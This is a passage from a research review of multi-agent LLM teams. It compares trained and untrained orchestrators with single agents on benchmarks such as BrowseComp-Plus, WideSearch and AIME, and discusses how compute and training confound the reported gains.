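| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news, but making an object in Minecraft does not. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made a wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up much of the budget, while the task itself needed very little of it.

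On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, every team design did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent. This result is less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Equal limits again didn't guarantee equal compute use. Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 285% for teams with an orchestrator, so these teams probably used more compute than the single agents. The extra compute makes the lack of any gain on BrowseComp-Plus more striking, and leaves some doubt about how much of the gain on Finance Agent came from dividing the work.

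Kim and colleagues found that using a team tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. K2.5 was an exception, scoring 60.6% on BrowseComp as a single agent and higher with its swarm. But Kim and colleagues studied untrained teams with limited budgets, while K2.5 had a trained orchestrator and no reported limit on the team's total work. Either difference could explain the exception.

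### Separating teamwork from training

*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of having a team from the effect of training. It uses Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both as a single agent and as a lead agent with parallel sub-agents, and trains each version by reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The table shows item F1 on WideSearch.

| | Single agent | Team | Gain from the team |
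|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 31.2% | 11.1 points |
| After training | 28.1% | 40.0% | 11.9 points |
| Gain from training | 8.0 points | 8.8 points | |

Training improved the team by only 0.8 points more than it improved the single agent. By this measure, nearly all of the team's advantage existed before it learned to coordinate. The difference in gains was larger on a stricter measure that counts only complete rows. The team's score rose by 6.9 points, from 8.4% to 15.3%, while the single agent's rose by 3.5, from 3.0% to 6.5%. Both still produced a fully correct table less than 1% of the time.

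Unlike Moonshot, Xu and colleagues also trained the sub-agents. To see which role mattered, they tested a trained lead agent with untrained sub-agents, and an untrained lead agent with trained sub-agents. Both combinations gained about the same amount on individual entries, but the one with trained sub-agents gained more on complete rows. So better orchestration accounts for only part of the 8.8 points, and the rest comes from sub-agents that search better.

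Training mattered most for larger teams. As Xu and colleagues added sub-agents, the untrained team improved at first but got worse at ten, probably because the lead agent couldn't reconcile their conflicting answers. The trained team kept improving up to ten sub-agents, the most it could run at once during training. This is good evidence that a team needs training to handle many sub-agents, even if a small team can work without it.

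This experiment doesn't control for compute. In training, the single agent could take 50 turns, while the lead agent could launch ten sub-agents in each of its ten turns. Each sub-agent could take 20 turns, which allows up to 2,000 sub-agent turns in total. Xu and colleagues tested whether more turns would help an untrained single agent, but its score soon levelled off, which they attribute to its fixed context length. Discard-all eased the same limit for K2.5, so a single agent that could clear its context might have kept improving.

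The team's advantage was also much smaller on ordinary questions. Over seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained team averaged 59.0% and the trained single agent 57.0%. The single agent led by 2.7 points on one of them, Natural Questions. Adding sub-agents helped most with filling in a large table, which splits naturally into separate searches.

### An orchestrator that learns when not to delegate

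*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator and, like Moonshot, keeps the sub-agents fixed. The orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, designs the whole team in one step by choosing the sub-agents and how information flows between them, then plays no further part. During GRPO training, it receives a reward of 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for creating sub-agents.

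Ke and colleagues built synthetic tasks with different structures to test when a team helps. Some were long chains in which each step depended on the previous answer, while others had independent parts. With sub-agents based on the same 7-billion-parameter model, the team beat a single agent on most structures but not on long chains. With GPT-OSS-120B as the sub-agents, most of the gains disappeared, because a strong model could already handle the structure alone and dividing the task added coordination work with little benefit.

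The exception was a set of tasks containing notes with false answers. The single agent usually accepted the notes, and its accuracy fell almost to zero, while the team did much better. In one example, the orchestrator added an agent to check the others' conclusions. But the orchestrator had trained on tasks with such notes and the single agent had no extra training, so the comparison doesn't show that teams resist false information better. A single agent trained on the same tasks might also learn to check the notes.

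The choice of starting model affected whether the orchestrator delegated. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning tended to solve the problem themselves and then create one simple sub-agent, even when the sub-agent was better at the task. This behavior became more common as training continued, and it resembles the serial collapse that Moonshot's bonuses are meant to prevent. An orchestrator that started from an ordinary instruction-following model usually settled on three sub-agents without a bonus.

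On public benchmarks, Ke and colleagues set the amount of delegation by hand, allowing at most one sub-agent for competition mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning is mostly sequential. After 20 training steps, the orchestrator passed every task to a single sub-agent, and it learned which kind to choose. It reached 66.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 62.1% for the best sub-agent used on every problem. The gain came from choosing sub-agents well, without any of them working in parallel, although some of the available sub-agents ran a debate internally.

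For web research, the orchestrator could create any number of sub-agents. It usually ran three or four searches at once and added an agent to combine the results. This team scored 11.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 8.6% for a single research agent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from several pages, it scored 49.0% compared with 46.4%. The team used several times as many searches, so it's unclear whether these gains of about 2.5 points came from orchestration or from the extra compute.

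Ke and colleagues also tried much stronger models as untrained orchestrators of the same sub-agents. GPT-5 scored 0.5% on BrowseComp-Plus and 25.9% on HotpotQA, both worse than a single research agent. This suggests that an orchestrator needs to learn how to use its sub-agents. The comparison may exaggerate the value of training, though, because GPT-5 had to design the team in an unfamiliar format and couldn't correct the plan once work began. Anthropic's prompted lead agent, which could read its sub-agents' findings and then send out more sub-agents, did far better than a single agent.

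The earlier AOrchestra experiment gives a cleaner comparison because fine-tuning changed only the orchestrator. Accuracy improved, but each task cost much more, and the sub-agents worked one at a time.

The table shows how far each study separates the three effects.

| Study | Having sub-agents | Training the orchestrator | Spending more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Mixed with compute and training | No untrained comparison | Not controlled |
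| Anthropic | Mixed with compute | No training reported | Not controlled |
| Tran and Kiela | Isolated, but without tools | No training | Same limit; also varied for a single agent |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly isolated, with tools | No training | Same limit on iterations |
| Xu and colleagues | Separated from training | Partly separated from sub-agent training | Not controlled |
| Ke and colleagues | Mixed with compute and training | Separated from sub-agent training | Not controlled |

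None of these studies both trained an orchestrator and gave it the same compute as a single agent. An experiment to fill this gap would train a single agent and an orchestrator on the same tasks, let the single agent manage its context, and give both the same total number of tokens. Adding a prompted orchestrator with the same sub-agents would show how much of any gain came from training. For now, the case for learned parallel work is strongest where speed matters, or where a task has many independent parts and won't fit into one context.

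### How large deployed swarms are

Moonshot's products now run far more sub-agents than these experiments did. Zhang lists up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. K3 has the same limit of 300 sub-agents. If a swarm reached both limits at once, each sub-agent would average about 13 steps in K2.6, slightly fewer than the 15 in K2.5, so the extra steps would come from adding sub-agents.

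These are product claims, and they don't show how many sub-agents the orchestrator worked with during training or whether the last 200 improve the result. Xu and colleagues tested at most ten at a time, and their untrained team was already getting worse at that size. Zhang treats Moonshot's figures as reports of what the company has deployed, not as evidence about training. Similarly, Anthropic has described sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler together, but according to Zhang, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed whether it trains its coding agents to coordinate.
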